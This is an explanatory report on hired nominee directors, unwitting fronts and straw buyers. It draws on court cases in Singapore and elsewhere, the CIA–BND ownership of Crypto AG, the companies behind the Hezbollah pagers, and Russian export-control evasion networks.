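The UK Supreme Court dealt with the same issue in 2010, when the tax authorities pursued a Mr Holland over unlawful dividends. According to the legal news site Global Insolvency, the court ruled that directing a company that sits on another company's board does not by itself make a person a de facto director of that second company. There has to be "something more", such as letters in which the person claims to be a director of the second company.

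### Did regulation end the trade or move it?

Regulation appears to have ended the mass trade on Sark, but at least part of it moved elsewhere. Edwards thought licensing directors should solve the islands' problem "once and for all". He preferred licensing to relying on tighter company rules in places such as the Isle of Man, because owners who still wanted nominees could probably find another finance centre to host their companies. Brannam told The Irish Times that a crackdown on Irish non-resident companies would just send the business to another jurisdiction.

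It is harder to tell whether the trade as a whole shrank. The Petre-Mearses' roughly 2,300 directorships show that a large business could survive the move, but not how many other Sark directors gave up or how many clients went elsewhere. Directors who moved had to find another government that would leave them alone, and they could no longer offer clients the tax advantages of living on Sark.

Unlike licensing, the rule change that ended the Sark board meetings removed the reason for paying a Sark director. Brannam thought a tax change could do the same for the some 40,000 non-resident companies registered in Ireland. He predicted that if Ireland began taxing them, as Britain had done with its own in 1988, a number of Sark directors "would vanish virtually overnight". But a tax change would not deter an owner who mainly wanted to stay hidden. Brannam suggested that Ireland make companies disclose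 their beneficial owners when they registered, which would have driven away any of his members' clients who were paying for secrecy.

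## What are hired nominees told, and how much do they know?

Sark's directors knew that they were directors, but often knew very little about their companies. Some nominees know even less. They take the title without learning what a director has to do, or can't name the companies they direct.

Tomas, the director of Larch Freight, could be in any of these positions:

- He is a full accomplice, who knows that a court has banned Marta and lies to the bank about who runs the company.
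- He wonders why Marta can't be the director herself, but he wants the fee and avoids asking.
- He believes a false story, perhaps that she is too ill to attend meetings.
- He knows nothing about Marta or the lorries, because his employer put his name on the register and told him nothing.
- He never agreed to be a director at all, and somebody has used a stolen copy of his identity card.

Nominees often fit more than one of these descriptions, because a person can know the job well while knowing very little about the crime.

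### Accomplices

Louise Jogia fronted for her husband, Bharat, much as Tomas would for Marta. According to Rediff's *Couple Banned from UK Companies for Breaching Disqualification Order* (2026), Bharat accepted a 13-year ban from directing or running British companies in 2014. He did not dispute that he had caused his jewellery business to wrongly claim more than £2 million from the tax authorities. He then controlled two other companies for over five years, and Louise was the official director of one of them. The couple paid personal bills from that company's bank account, so she could hardly have claimed to know only about the paperwork. Birmingham Crown Court gave her a seven-month suspended prison sentence and him a nine-month one.

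Professionals can be accomplices too. Wang Junjie, a director of a Singapore corporate service provider, was also a director of two client companies. AsiaOne's *$3b money laundering case* reports that he conspired with a client, later convicted of money laundering, to inflate one company's revenue and profits. Investigators also found that he had forged a software contract to help the company open a bank account. In July 2026, a court sentenced him to 32 weeks in jail. Making false documents is much better evidence of what a director knew than only signing what other people send him.

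### The 90-year-old owner

It is harder to tell what one 90-year-old British man knew. Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm, offered him to an American client, Marianna Olszewski, as the pretended owner of her money. BBC's *Panama Papers*, based on leaked documents from the firm, reports that she wanted to recover $1.8 million held through an offshore company. The bank would not release the money without knowing who owned the company.

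The firm proposed a "natural person" whose name it would give to the bank as the beneficial owner. It normally charged $30,000 for the first year and $15,000 for each later year, but it offered Olszewski a discounted price of $10,000 and then $7,500. That discounted price doesn't look unusual, because the Vanuatu provider that quoted Nielson and Sharman a price for a similar service would have charged about $11,800 on the same sum.

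The firm wrote in an email that it would have to "make him sign lots of documents to cover us". He would also have to sign resignations and prove that he was rich enough to own the money. The emails don't show what he understood, but anyone who had to prove that he was rich enough to have 1.8 million dollars would probably realise that he was posing as the owner of somebody else's money. He might still not know who the real owner was, or why she was hiding. The BBC gives the client's fees but not the man's pay. Mossack Fonseca denied that it provided such services to deceive banks, and Olszewski did not respond to the BBC.

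### People who avoid asking

Sim Chee Wei, a 40-year-old Singaporean, set up two companies for a stranger he had met through a friend and became their only director. He did not learn the stranger's name or ask how the businesses would operate, whether they would have employees or where their offices would be. The Straits Times' *Jail, fine for man who registered shell companies* (2026) reports that he opened a bank account for one of them and gave the friend its details. In August 2022, the account received about US$210,000 from an American company that fraudsters had deceived. When Sim noticed the money, he tried to withdraw it for himself, but the bank had already flagged it. His attempt to take the money, rather than ask what it was for, suggests that he did not believe he was a partner in a real business.

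According to UA.News' *A man became the director of a shell agricultural company in Odesa*, a 33-year-old man in Ukraine let other people use his name for $200. He handed over his documents, signed papers that contained false information and registered a company that was supposed to grow grain and oilseeds. He signed no contracts and managed no accounts. Other people used the company to turn bank balances into cash for businesses that were evading tax.

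He had never intended to run the farm, so he knew he was a director in name only. It is less clear whether he knew about the tax scheme. The charge didn't depend on that, because the article of the criminal code he broke covers false documents in company registration. The court gave him a three-year prison sentence with a one-year probationary period and barred him from management posts for three years.

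In 2003 Thor Chwee Hwa opened a bank account in her own name after an employee of her husband's electronics recycling firm took her to do so. CNA's *Jail for wife of ex-Citiraya boss accused of pocketing US$51 million* reports that she knew she had no reason to open an account for a firm she didn't work for, and that she knew she would not control the account. She did not know that her husband had arranged for his finance chief to operate it. The account received more than US$1.1 million within two weeks.

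Thor left Singapore in January 2005, a week after anti-corruption investigators questioned her, and spent nearly two decades abroad. Her flight may reflect what she learned from the investigators more than what she had known at the bank. She pleaded guilty to helping her husband keep the benefits of crime, and in May 2026 a court jailed her for a year and ten months. His case had not yet been decided.

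### People given a false story

In January 2022 a woman calling herself Judy messaged N. M. Pranesh, a Singapore soldier, on Telegram. Alkhatib (2026) reports in *Jail for man who had firm opened in his name* that she offered him S$10,000 over two months to help her set up a company that would sell watches from China. She called it an investment plan. Pranesh gave an unknown man his login details for Singpass, Singapore's digital identity system.

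Judy and others also told him what to say to the corporate service provider that would form the company. On a video call, he held up his identity card and persuaded the provider's representative that the company was for his own use. He paid the S$650 formation fee himself. Within three weeks, the company's account received about US$275,000 from a love scam victim in Germany and her company.

The prosecutor said Pranesh knew Judy and her associates were doing something illegal. His lawyer said Pranesh hadn't known the full extent of it and was never paid. Both accounts could be true. The story about watches gave him a reason to agree, but he should have realized from the instructions to hide Judy from the provider that the story was incomplete. He went to prison for 11 months.

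Er Beng Hwa was misled about the job itself. He was unemployed when Zheng Jia, a chartered accountant in Singapore, recruited him as a local director for foreign clients' companies. According to the Singapore High Court's judgment in *Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia* (2025), Er asked what a local director was responsible for, and Zheng told him that he needed only to sign registration and banking papers. Zheng said his firm would check the clients and the accounts, and that Er need not manage the companies or look at their transactions. He also promised to "manage his risk" through a letter with each client.

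No such letter could remove a director's legal duties. Er didn't know what work the firm did, but he asked nothing more because he wanted the money. He became a director of 186 companies, one of which received more than US$2.1 million in stolen funds through accounts that only its foreign director could operate.

### People told nothing

A nominee who does not know which companies she directs cannot ask questions about them. Chen Lu was a director of Union International Consultancy, a Singapore service provider whose clients came mainly from China, and Li Xuan worked for the firm. In 2020 they recruited Li's mother-in-law, aged 69, as the resident director that Singapore law requires. The Independent Singapore's *SPF* (2026), a news report on the case, puts the number of companies at 108.

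Chen and Li did not tell the older woman when the companies were incorporated, who the clients were or what their businesses did, and they gave her no way to contact the foreign directors. Two of the companies received about US$540,000 from business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate executives to get a company to send them money. It isn't clear what she thought she had agreed to, though a request from a daughter-in-law probably needed less explanation than one from a stranger.

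According to Singapore Police Force's *Director And Employee Of Corporate Service Provider Sentenced For Companies Act Offences* (2026), a court jailed Chen for three months and three weeks and Li for two months in September 2026 for abetting a breach of duty by a nominee director they had recruited. The case against them therefore depended on how little she knew. Chen had conspired with Li to get her to claim falsely that she knew about the companies' affairs, although nominees usually have a reason to understate what they knew.

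Lee Chia Yen and Lee Ay Ling used a similar method with strangers. Singapore Police Force's *Former Directors Of Corporate Service Provider Jailed For Companies Act Offences* (2025) describes online advertisements that offered easy income for acting as a director. The pair made two local recruits directors of 109 companies in about four months and deliberately kept them uninformed. Sixteen of the companies received more than US$14.6 million from fraud victims.

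Even someone with long experience in company administration can end up not knowing what her companies do. Michelle Wong had worked in the field for 17 years and had helped form more than 1,400 companies. Her job at Statrys included serving as a nominee director for its clients. Rakshika (2026) reports in *Jobless woman stuck with company directorships she cannot legally quit* that Wong left Statrys in April 2025 but was still a director of 15 of its clients' companies 14 months later. She could not resign from a company that had no other resident director. "I don't know what these companies are doing," she told the newspaper. She also lost a new job within days because the employer discovered her directorships.

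Wong was seeking compensation from Statrys, so she had a reason to stress how little she knew. But she had also complained to the police, the registrar and government ministers, which a willing front would have had little reason to do.

### People who never agreed

Swedish police warn in a leaflet that criminals often use other people's identities in company schemes, with or without the owners' knowledge. It is not always clear whether an identity was lent or stolen. Pranesh agreed to one company, but anyone with his Singpass login could have tried to use it for something else.

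A careless service provider can make such abuse easier. Singapore's company registrar, ACRA (2025), announced the conviction of three people whom providers had authorised to file company documents. They had faced 64 charges over false declarations and a failure to obtain proper consent documents for director appointments. Without a consent document, the provider has little to show that the director agreed, even if he did.

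An organiser who needs only someone to appear in public can also invent a person. HyperVerse, a cryptocurrency investment scheme, presented an actor as its chief executive, Steven Reece Lewis, who never existed. Its promotional material gave him degrees from Leeds and Cambridge and a career at Goldman Sachs. In January 2024 US prosecutors charged Sam Lee, chairman of the company that operated HyperVerse, with conspiracy to commit fraud. An actor in a part like this does not have to sign company documents or lend his own name, so he could more easily believe that he was making advertisements. He would be no use as a nominee, though, because nobody posing as Reece Lewis could have shown a service provider a genuine identity card, as Pranesh could.

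### Who agrees to do it?

The Swedish word for a hired front man is *målvakt*, or goalkeeper, and the Dutch equivalent is *katvanger*. The Swedish police (Polisen, 2022) set out nine profiles of målvakter in a presentation. One is a criminal's relative or friend who doesn't understand what a seat on a board may lead to. Another cares only about the money and usually has very large debts with the state's debt collectors. A third is young, naive and poor, and either looks up to older criminals or owes them something. The police add that criminals may exploit young people who have recently arrived in Sweden.

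These types come from police experience, not from a survey of who gets recruited, and they fit some cases better than others. Li's mother-in-law matches the description of the unaware relative, but Louise Jogia, who was just as close to the person she fronted for, knew what she was doing.

The indebted målvakt also suggests that principals don't always want somebody with a clean record. A person with heavy debts is cheap to hire, but a bank that checks his credit history is more likely to turn him away. A principal who needs the company to look respectable for years has reason to pay for somebody with a cleaner record, while one who plans to empty the account and abandon the company may not care.

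The pay in these cases was mostly low. Er received S$50 a year for each company and another S$50 when he helped with tasks such as opening an account, although Zheng's clients seem to have paid S$1,000 to S$1,400 a year for the whole service. Er later moved to a salary of S$1,400 a month. Wong received an annual bonus of S$150 per company. Mothership's *7 men & 1 woman, aged 22 to 56, arrested* (2025) reports that suspects in a police operation against shell companies were allegedly offered S$500 to S$1,700 for registering between 90 and 480 corporate SIM cards.

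Pay is a poor guide to what a nominee knew. An offer of S$10,000 for two months of very little work ought to have worried Pranesh, but the man in Odesa knowingly signed false papers for $200. A small fee may help a recruiter by making the job look like routine administration.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Most of these nominees became known because somebody traced stolen money to a company in their name. In the two Singapore schemes that kept directors uninformed, police connected fraud money to 18 of the 217 companies, or about 8 per cent. If each of the other 199 companies had had its own director, the fraud would not have led police to any of those directors. Some of these companies presumably served honest businesses, and others may have helped criminals who were never caught.

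Ekobrottsmyndigheten (2021), Sweden's Economic Crime Authority, examined a selection of companies that it had already identified as having målvakter (front men) on their boards. Like the FATF and Egmont Group cases, this sample leaves out any front man who escaped notice. The authority found that people commonly bought companies with no auditor, and it also looked at how often prosecutors had held the målvakter and their principals responsible. Ekobrottsmyndigheten (2025) describes companies represented by målvakter as a frequent feature of economic crime and thinks a large amount of such crime goes undetected.

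Known nominees' accounts of themselves may also be unreliable, because a defendant who wants a shorter sentence has good reason to present himself as naive rather than dishonest. Er's conversation with Zheng is better evidence than most, because it comes from facts that Zheng admitted even though they made his own conduct look worse.

Singapore also contributes a large share of the well-documented cases. It requires a resident director, prosecutes directors who fail to supervise their companies and publishes the results. In a country that prosecuted only accomplices, the convicted nominees would all seem to know a great deal. The Singapore cases show that organisers can run large schemes with directors who know almost nothing, but they can't show how common such ignorance is among nominees in general.

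### What ignorance excuses

Ignorance is a better defence to some charges than to others. A laundering charge may depend on what the nominee knew or had grounds to suspect. Sim pleaded guilty to possessing property suspected of being criminal proceeds, so the prosecutor didn't have to show that he knew about the fraud. In many countries, a court can also treat someone as if he knew the truth when he strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. This is called wilful blindness, and it requires more than carelessness.

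Ignorance is a much weaker excuse against a charge of failing to supervise. Singapore's Companies Act requires directors to use reasonable diligence, and a director who never learns what the company does has usually broken that rule. The maximum penalty is a S$5,000 fine or 12 months in prison. Prosecutors can bring both kinds of charge together, as they did against Gladys Lim, who was sentenced to 21 months in prison, according to Singapore Police Force's *Woman Sentenced To 21 Months Imprisonment For Money Laundering Offences* (2026).

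For several years the Singapore courts mostly treated neglect as a minor offence. A 2017 High Court decision, *Abdul Ghani*, made a fine the starting point for a director who was merely negligent. The judge thought that bans and civil claims were enough to deter carelessness, and that harsher punishment might discourage honest business. When courts did impose prison sentences, they were short. Caproasia (2024) reports that Felicia Tham, a nominee who had given foreign directors control of three companies' accounts, was sentenced to 16 days after 2.87 million dollars of fraud money passed through those accounts. Legal Wires reports that Chai Chung Hoong, a chartered accountant, was sentenced to six weeks for his failures as a nominee director, and that the High Court dismissed his appeal in 2023.

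The High Court took a different approach in the Zheng Jia case. Zheng was a director of 384 companies, and his contracts with clients limited his duties to signing forms and resolutions. He admitted that he understood a director's duties, including the duty to make sure a company wasn't involved in anything illegal. A district judge found him merely negligent and fined him S$8,500.

Three High Court judges replaced the fine with ten months in prison. They saw nothing in common between a director who makes a mistake and one whose business is to ignore what his companies do. Zheng had intended to neglect his companies from the start, and his clients were paying for that neglect. The judges concluded that such directors act "knowingly, if not intentionally". This is close to wilful blindness, but Zheng did not need to suspect any particular client, only to know that somebody could abuse the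 companies.

A professional nominee of this kind should now expect a prison sentence unless he can explain why he should not get one. The court set out three sentencing bands: up to four months, five to eight months, and nine to twelve months. Judges choose a band by weighing factors such as whether the director checked the client, watched the bank account, made a profit or hid what he was doing.

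Zheng's lawyer argued that it was unfair to punish a director for losses he could not foresee. The judges partly agreed, and gave the amount stolen less weight than the director's own conduct because the amount is usually outside his control. But Zheng's sentence for recruiting Er was longer than his sentence for his own neglect, partly because the thefts involved were much larger.

Er's ignorance counted mainly against Zheng. The judges treated it as a serious aggravating factor that Zheng had exploited an unemployed man who was paid very little and didn't know a director's duties. Er had already pleaded guilty to failing in his duties and received a S$4,000 fine and a ban. Not knowing the law did not prevent his conviction, but it probably helped keep him out of prison.

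After this ruling, a recruiter who withholds information from a nominee risks a longer sentence. Some recruiters may respond by giving their nominees real information and time to use it. But it would be easier to teach them a few convincing answers, as Judy's associates did with Pranesh before his video call.

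## How have states used people who did not know whom they served?

In 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. Together they hid their ownership for more than twenty years and rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. Most of the people who designed and sold the machines did not know who owned the company.

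*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) relies on a CIA history and a BND oral history obtained by the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* is not an independent account, because it draws on the same documents and was written by people who advised the journalists on technical matters. The agencies may have exaggerated their success in these internal histories, but they had little reason to lie in them about which managers knew the secret.

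### How a chain of owners hid the CIA

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto, had hidden his ownership since the early 1950s to save tax. According to Crypto Museum, a Liechtenstein holding entity owned the company. The entity appeared to belong to the law firm Marxer and Goop, but the firm had signed it over to Hagelin's private foundation on a form with a blank space for the new owner's name. If anyone asked who owned it, the lawyers could reply that they did not discuss their clients.

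The spy agencies kept this arrangement and added to it. In June 1970, the lawyers issued another blank form to Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft (DTG), a German firm that held assets for other people. DTG gave it to the German government's property administration, which gave it to the BND. The BND then transferred half of the company's bearer shares to the CIA.

Each intermediary knew only about the next one. The lawyers thought DTG was the owner, and DTG thought the property administration was. A court that forced the lawyers to talk would have learned the name of a German firm, but not that spies were involved. Even so, the lawyers presumably realised that somebody badly wanted to stay hidden. According to the BND history, quoted by Miller, their annual fee was "less for the extensive work but more for their silence and acceptance".

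### Who knew inside the company

Only one member of Crypto's new board, Sture Nyberg, knew that the CIA was involved. He had managed the company for Hagelin and now became its chief executive. The two agencies set company policy at private meetings and relied on Nyberg to carry it out.

Managers at Crypto often led staff to believe that outside changes to their designs came from the German manufacturer Siemens, acting as a consultant. Siemens did advise Crypto, in return for 5 per cent of its sales, and had agreed to pose as its owner if anyone asked. But German government codebreakers also used Siemens to pass on their own instructions. The NSA, the American codebreaking agency, sent its designs through the electronics company Motorola and a fake consultancy.

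The people who understood the machines best found the story least convincing. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, travelled to Damascus to deal with Syrian complaints and fixed the weakness in the machines. The NSA then found it could no longer read Syria's messages. In 1977 Heinz Wagner, who had succeeded Nyberg and knew the secret, fired Frutiger. The CIA and NSA thought this was a mistake, because an angry former employee might be more dangerous than a suspicious one on the payroll.

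Accounts differ on how much Frutiger knew. According to the CIA history, he worked out the secret. But he told a Swiss newspaper in 2020 that he had known all about it, had cooperated with the CIA and NSA, and had left because his conscience troubled him. Crypto Museum thinks the minutes of a 1975 meeting support his claim that he knew.

Wagner soon hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She found flaws in the machines and designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it could not break. By the time managers noticed, 50 machines with the algorithm were in production. The managers sold these machines to banks to keep them away from foreign governments. Wagner eventually told some of the researchers that Crypto "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". The researchers took this to mean that the German government was restricting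 the company, and the explanation seems to have quietened them for a while.

The agencies decided they needed someone in the company who knew everything and whom the engineers would respect. In 1979 they invited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, to Munich for what looked like job interviews with Crypto and Siemens. When the others went to lunch, a BND officer asked him whether he understood who really owned Crypto, and Widman agreed to help before he left the room.

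Widman's job was to design weaknesses that would look like ordinary mistakes if found, and to reassure customers. After the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina suspected that its Crypto equipment had let Britain read its messages. Widman told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken only an outdated voice scrambler, and they kept buying. An engineer who didn't know the secret might have investigated and agreed with the customer, as Frutiger had in Syria.

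But employees who knew the secret caused problems too. Crypto Museum describes an earlier research chief who could not cope with the secrecy, the angry customers and the suspicious colleagues. He began to drink, and Crypto fired him after an alcohol-related traffic accident. Widman coped much better, but because he knew the secret, he was able to make demands. He refused to rig machines for certain customers and insisted on sharing the technical secrets with Swedish intelligence.

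Most of the executives who knew whom they served believed in the cause and so took no money beyond their salaries. Widman was one of several exceptions, and the agencies substantially raised his secret pay as he approached retirement.

### The salesman who had nothing to confess

In March 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's best salesmen. He could not have revealed that the CIA owned the company, because he didn't know. But the agencies weren't sure what he knew and feared that he would say something incriminating.

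The Iranians held Bühler for nine months and released him in return for a million dollars. The BND secretly supplied the money after the CIA declined to contribute. Bühler came home traumatised and suspected that Iran knew more about his employer than he did. Crypto fired him, again against the agencies' wishes, and he contacted Frutiger. In 1994 both appeared in a Swiss television report about the company, Frutiger with his identity hidden.

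Swiss police questioned the board and examined the machines but found no evidence. Michael Grupe, by then chief executive, knew the truth but denied it on television. According to the CIA history, his performance "may have saved the program". At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran soon started buying again. The affair frightened the Germans, who sold their half of Crypto to the CIA for about $17 million.

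The CIA kept the company until 2018, long after Bühler had accused the firm on television of working for the BND. In 2020, journalists proved who had owned it by publishing what the CIA and BND had written in their own histories.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the ownership since 1993, according to Electrospaces (2020), which translated the summary of a Swiss parliamentary report. The service used that knowledge to decrypt foreign messages but didn't tell the responsible minister. Swissinfo reports that the government ministers then in office learned of the affair only in autumn 2019. The original report, Swiss Parliament (2020), criticises the service's director for playing down the matter that year, but notes that his predecessor had not told him about it.

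### The companies behind the exploding pagers

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Most belonged to members of Hezbollah, an Iran-backed Lebanese armed movement and political party. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Kravchenko, writing for the Ukrainian news site Babel, reports that the explosions killed at least 39 people and injured nearly 3,000, not all of them Hezbollah members.

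The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Gold Apollo said it had only licensed the brand and that BAC Consulting in Budapest had made the pagers. BAC's owner and chief executive was Cristiana Bársony-Arcidiacono, a 49-year-old with a doctorate who spoke seven languages and had done humanitarian work in Africa and Europe. Reuters' *On the trail of the mystery woman whose company licensed exploding pagers* (2024) quotes her telling NBC News, "I am just the intermediate." A Hungarian government spokesman also said that BAC was a trading intermediary, with no factory in Hungary, according to the New York Sun's *The Mystery Behind the Woman Linked to the Pagers That Exploded*.

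Hungarian intelligence officers interviewed Bársony-Arcidiacono several times, and she gave them contracts, invoices and receipts, according to Telex's *Hungarian-Italian woman implicated in pager blasts turned contracts and invoices over* (2024). She said that Norta Global, a company registered in Bulgaria, had ordered the pagers and that they had gone straight from Hong Kong to the customer without passing through Hungary. She could not say who had made the pagers or where.

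Bank transfers support part of her account. Between March 2023 and June 2024, Norta sent BAC more than a million euros in instalments. Over the same period, BAC paid more than 717,000 euros to Gold Apollo and smaller sums to other companies, including one that made the pagers' displays. BAC therefore seems to have passed on most of what it received, as an intermediary would, but the payments don't show whether she knew whose money it was.

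Telex's unnamed sources said the authorities had concluded that she was "just a stooge" who did not know the real background to the deal or what the pagers were for. Her decision to hand over the documents fits this, though a knowing participant would also have wanted to appear ignorant to investigators. Bulgarian officials confirmed that Norta had sent money to BAC and said the pagers had never been in Bulgaria. Norta's owner had disappeared by then, so nobody could ask him who had placed the order with his company.

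Two retired officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later described the operation on American television, masked and under false names. In CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, one says that Mossad made the pagers itself and set up shell companies, including one in Hungary, to trick Gold Apollo into working with it. Mossad also hired the saleswoman who usually sold Gold Apollo's products to Hezbollah. The officer said she didn't know whom she was working for and offered Hezbollah the first batch free as an upgrade.

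Bársony-Arcidiacono was useful because her company, BAC, could sign a licence and make payments. Hezbollah already trusted the saleswoman, and she could recommend the pagers sincerely. An undercover officer would have had to build that trust from nothing and maintain it by lying about the pagers.

The officers' account is first-hand, but they are proud of the operation and nobody outside Mossad can check most of it. CBS News does not name the Hungarian company. Even if it was BAC, it is unclear whether Mossad persuaded Bársony-Arcidiacono to start the business or sent orders to one she already owned. It is also unclear whether Norta's owner knew more than she did.

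Hungary may have passed her documents to Iran. In April 2026 the Washington Post published extracts from a phone call between the Hungarian and Iranian foreign ministers, made less than two weeks after the explosions. According to Kravchenko, the Hungarian minister promised to share everything his country's investigators had collected. Lidovky.cz's *Maďarsko na straně Íránu*, a Czech report on the same story, says the Post had a copy of the Hungarian government's record of the call. The record shows the promise, but not whether Iran received the files.

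### When is an ignorant front more useful?

A front who doesn't know who the sponsor is can't reveal it. This mattered in the pager operation because the explosions were certain to lead investigators to the company that supplied the pagers. Bársony-Arcidiacono could point them to Norta but apparently no further. If she had known about Mossad, keeping its role secret would have depended on her silence once investigators questioned her.

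She also kept her contracts and invoices, which an accomplice might have destroyed. An innocent business owner has no reason to destroy such records and every reason to hand them over when the police ask. A service that uses an unwitting front should therefore expect investigators to see all her records, and keeping her ignorant protects the service only if those records name another stand-in.

The length of an operation matters too. Norta paid BAC for about 15 months, and BAC seems to have received only one pager, probably a sample. Crypto's engineers examined the same machines for years while customers kept sending them complaints, so they had more and more evidence that something was wrong. An ignorant front is much better suited to a job with few decisions and a clear end than to one that requires an expert to look closely at the product every day.

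Israel's operations inside Iran divided the work in a similar way. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reports that before the air attacks of June 2025, Israeli planners arranged for truck drivers to smuggle tons of "metallic equipment" into the country, without knowing that they were carrying weapon parts for commando teams. Mossad recruited agents, all Iranians or citizens of third countries, for jobs such as attacking air defences and watching scientists' homes. Unlike the drivers, an agent who attacks an air-defence battery has to know what he is doing, but he might still be wrong about which country he is working for.

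An unwitting helper may also refuse the job or go to the police once he notices something odd. A driver who opens a crate has made no promise to keep quiet and may have committed no crime that he knows of. An agent who has already broken the law for a foreign service has much more to lose by reporting it, and the service can threaten him or pay him more. It can't do the same to the driver without telling him that there is a secret to keep.

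Crypto's owners told the truth to the few people who had to give strange orders or lie to customers, and gave everyone else a cover story. But the people who knew could not fully protect the secret from those who didn't. After Wagner fired Frutiger, Frutiger still knew what he had seen in the machines. Bühler, who knew less than either man, talked to reporters and did more damage than anyone who had been in on the secret.

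## How do Russian and Iranian procurement networks use front companies and straw buyers?

Procurement networks usually hide the buyer, whereas Mossad's companies hid the seller of the pagers. A Russian weapons laboratory can't openly order a military-grade instrument from an American manufacturer, because US export controls require a licence and the government would almost certainly refuse one. The laboratory needs a straw buyer, a person or company that buys in its own name on behalf of someone the supplier would turn away.

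Much of what these networks buy is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a university and a missile factory may both want an oscilloscope, which displays electrical signals. The supplier can't tell from the product alone whether an order is suspicious, so it has to rely on what the buyer says about who will use it.

### The links in the chain

A full chain has seven links, although one company can fill several of them.

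| Link | Role in the purchase | Where a human name is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted buyer | Places the order at home | Not needed on any foreign document |
| Purchasing company | Finds the product and arranges the money | Can usually stay off the supplier's documents |
| Intermediary in a third country | Buys the goods, or receives them and sends them on | A director on the register and a contact for the supplier |
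| False end user | Appears on the documents as the party that will use the goods | A signature on the end-use statement, which declares who will use them and why |
| Supplier | Makes or sells the goods | Its own staff, whom the buyer usually deceives |
| Shipper | Moves the goods across borders | A sender, a recipient and sometimes a driver |
| Payment route | Brings the money to the supplier | Someone to open each bank account and answer the bank's questions |

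The money usually takes a different path from the goods. A transfer from Moscow would reveal the buyer, so the purchasing company pays through firms in other countries. The supplier's bank sees a local customer paying a bill, while a customs officer sees a parcel addressed to a freight company in Germany. Neither can easily tell that the payment and the parcel belong to the same Russian order.

### From Moscow to a house in New Hampshire

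The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yevgeniy Grinin et al* (2022), an indictment of five Russians and two US residents, describes all seven links in the network around Serniya Engineering, a Moscow equipment company. Prosecutors allege that Serniya and a related company, Sertal, bought American technology for customers including Russia's defence ministry, its intelligence services and its state nuclear corporation. Both US residents later pleaded guilty. But four of the Russians were still at large in late 2024, according to Meduza's *Dual U.S.-Russian national pleads guilty to helping Moscow acquire sensitive dual-use electronics* (2024), so no court had tested the case against them.

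Orders began with Aleksey Ippolitov, who collected requests from Russian institutes. Yevgeniy Grinin and Svetlana Skvortsova, who worked for Sertal, arranged the funding and shipping and told Boris Livshits what to buy. Livshits was a Russian who had once lived in Brooklyn and spoke English.

In February 2022, Livshits bought a spectrum analyser, which measures electromagnetic signals, from a Florida company for $14,065. The seller sent it to Strandway, a shell company Livshits controlled, at Alexey Brayman's home in Merrimack, New Hampshire. In March, Livshits sent Brayman shipping labels for Hamburg and a certificate that falsely gave Malaysia as the country of origin.

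By late April the device was in Russia. Livshits told the Florida company this in an email complaining that the device was badly calibrated. When an employee replied that sanctions ruled out any further contact, Livshits objected that he had bought it "not as myself, but as a US company". An American company would also have needed a licence, because the device was going to Russia.

Majory and Photon Pro in Britain and Invention Bridge in Spain paid the money into Strandway's account at a Brooklyn bank. On 31 July 2019, for example, Majory paid in $18,550, and Livshits sent $18,500 to a technology company in Colorado the same day. Strandway passed on most of what it received, as did BAC, the Hungarian company in the pager operation.

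### Real people and invented ones

Livshits paid people in the United States to open bank accounts for his shell companies. In August 2019, one of them, Vadim Yermolenko of New Jersey, sent him the logins, passwords and security answers for five companies' accounts. Yermolenko also supplied his spouse's signature for tax and bank forms. It isn't clear whether the spouse knew what the signature was for.

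Yermolenko had to do some of the work himself. When a bank would not send a transfer to Iceland in April 2022, Livshits told him to telephone or, preferably, visit the bank. Livshits also told him to say, if anyone asked, that the payment was for bicycle parts, sporting goods and textiles, although the invoice was for deep-sea navigation and communications equipment. Three months later, Yermolenko signed a US government form as Strandway's "Director", promising that the company would not re-export a signal generator.

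Strandway's other representative, David Wetzky, did not exist. Livshits used the name to write to suppliers and put it on invoices and end-use statements. In August 2022 he asked Brayman to sign an invoice as "Tate Olsen", apparently another invented name.

Because Wetzky was invented, the network didn't have to pay him and he couldn't testify against it. But like HyperVerse's invented chief executive, he couldn't pass identity checks. He also couldn't receive parcels, so the network still needed Yermolenko and Brayman.

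Besides lending his address, Brayman discussed with Livshits in March 2022 getting goods to Russia through Germany "by hook or by crook", and in May he threw away a certificate of origin on Livshits's instructions. Fisher (2025) reports in *NH ‘Etsy’ Dad Sentenced in Russian Weapons Scheme* that Brayman used a home business selling crafts and night lights to conceal the shipments. A judge gave him two years' probation and a $10,000 fine.

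Yermolenko received 30 months in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Resident Sentenced to 30 Months in Prison*, more than $12 million passed through accounts he owned or controlled. The judge ordered him to forfeit $75,547, about 0.6 per cent of that amount.

### A more convincing customer

Aratos, a group of technology companies belonging to the Greek businessman Nikolaos Bogonikolos, was a much more plausible customer for military-grade test equipment than someone at a private house. It had worked with NATO, and one of its companies was a finalist in a NATO innovation competition in 2021.

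The Insider, an investigative news site that covers Russia, reports that a Minnesota supplier turned down a direct order from Grinin in 2018 and that Bogonikolos agreed to place it instead. Between 2018 and 2020 he bought ten antennas designed for the crews of armoured vehicles, telling the Florida manufacturer that they were for pleasure yachts in the Netherlands. He also declared his own firm the end user of 20 electronic converters that went to a unit of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

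Unlike Strandway, which was only a shell, Aratos was a front company whose reputation made the false statements easier to believe. That reputation also meant Bogonikolos lied to suppliers under his own name, while Livshits avoided doing so by calling himself Wetzky. Bogonikolos pleaded guilty and received a 15-month sentence.

### How investigators connected the companies

The network's emails are the strongest evidence in the indictment because they show who gave the orders. In them, Livshits tells Yermolenko which accounts to open, and Skvortsova tells Livshits which company to bill.

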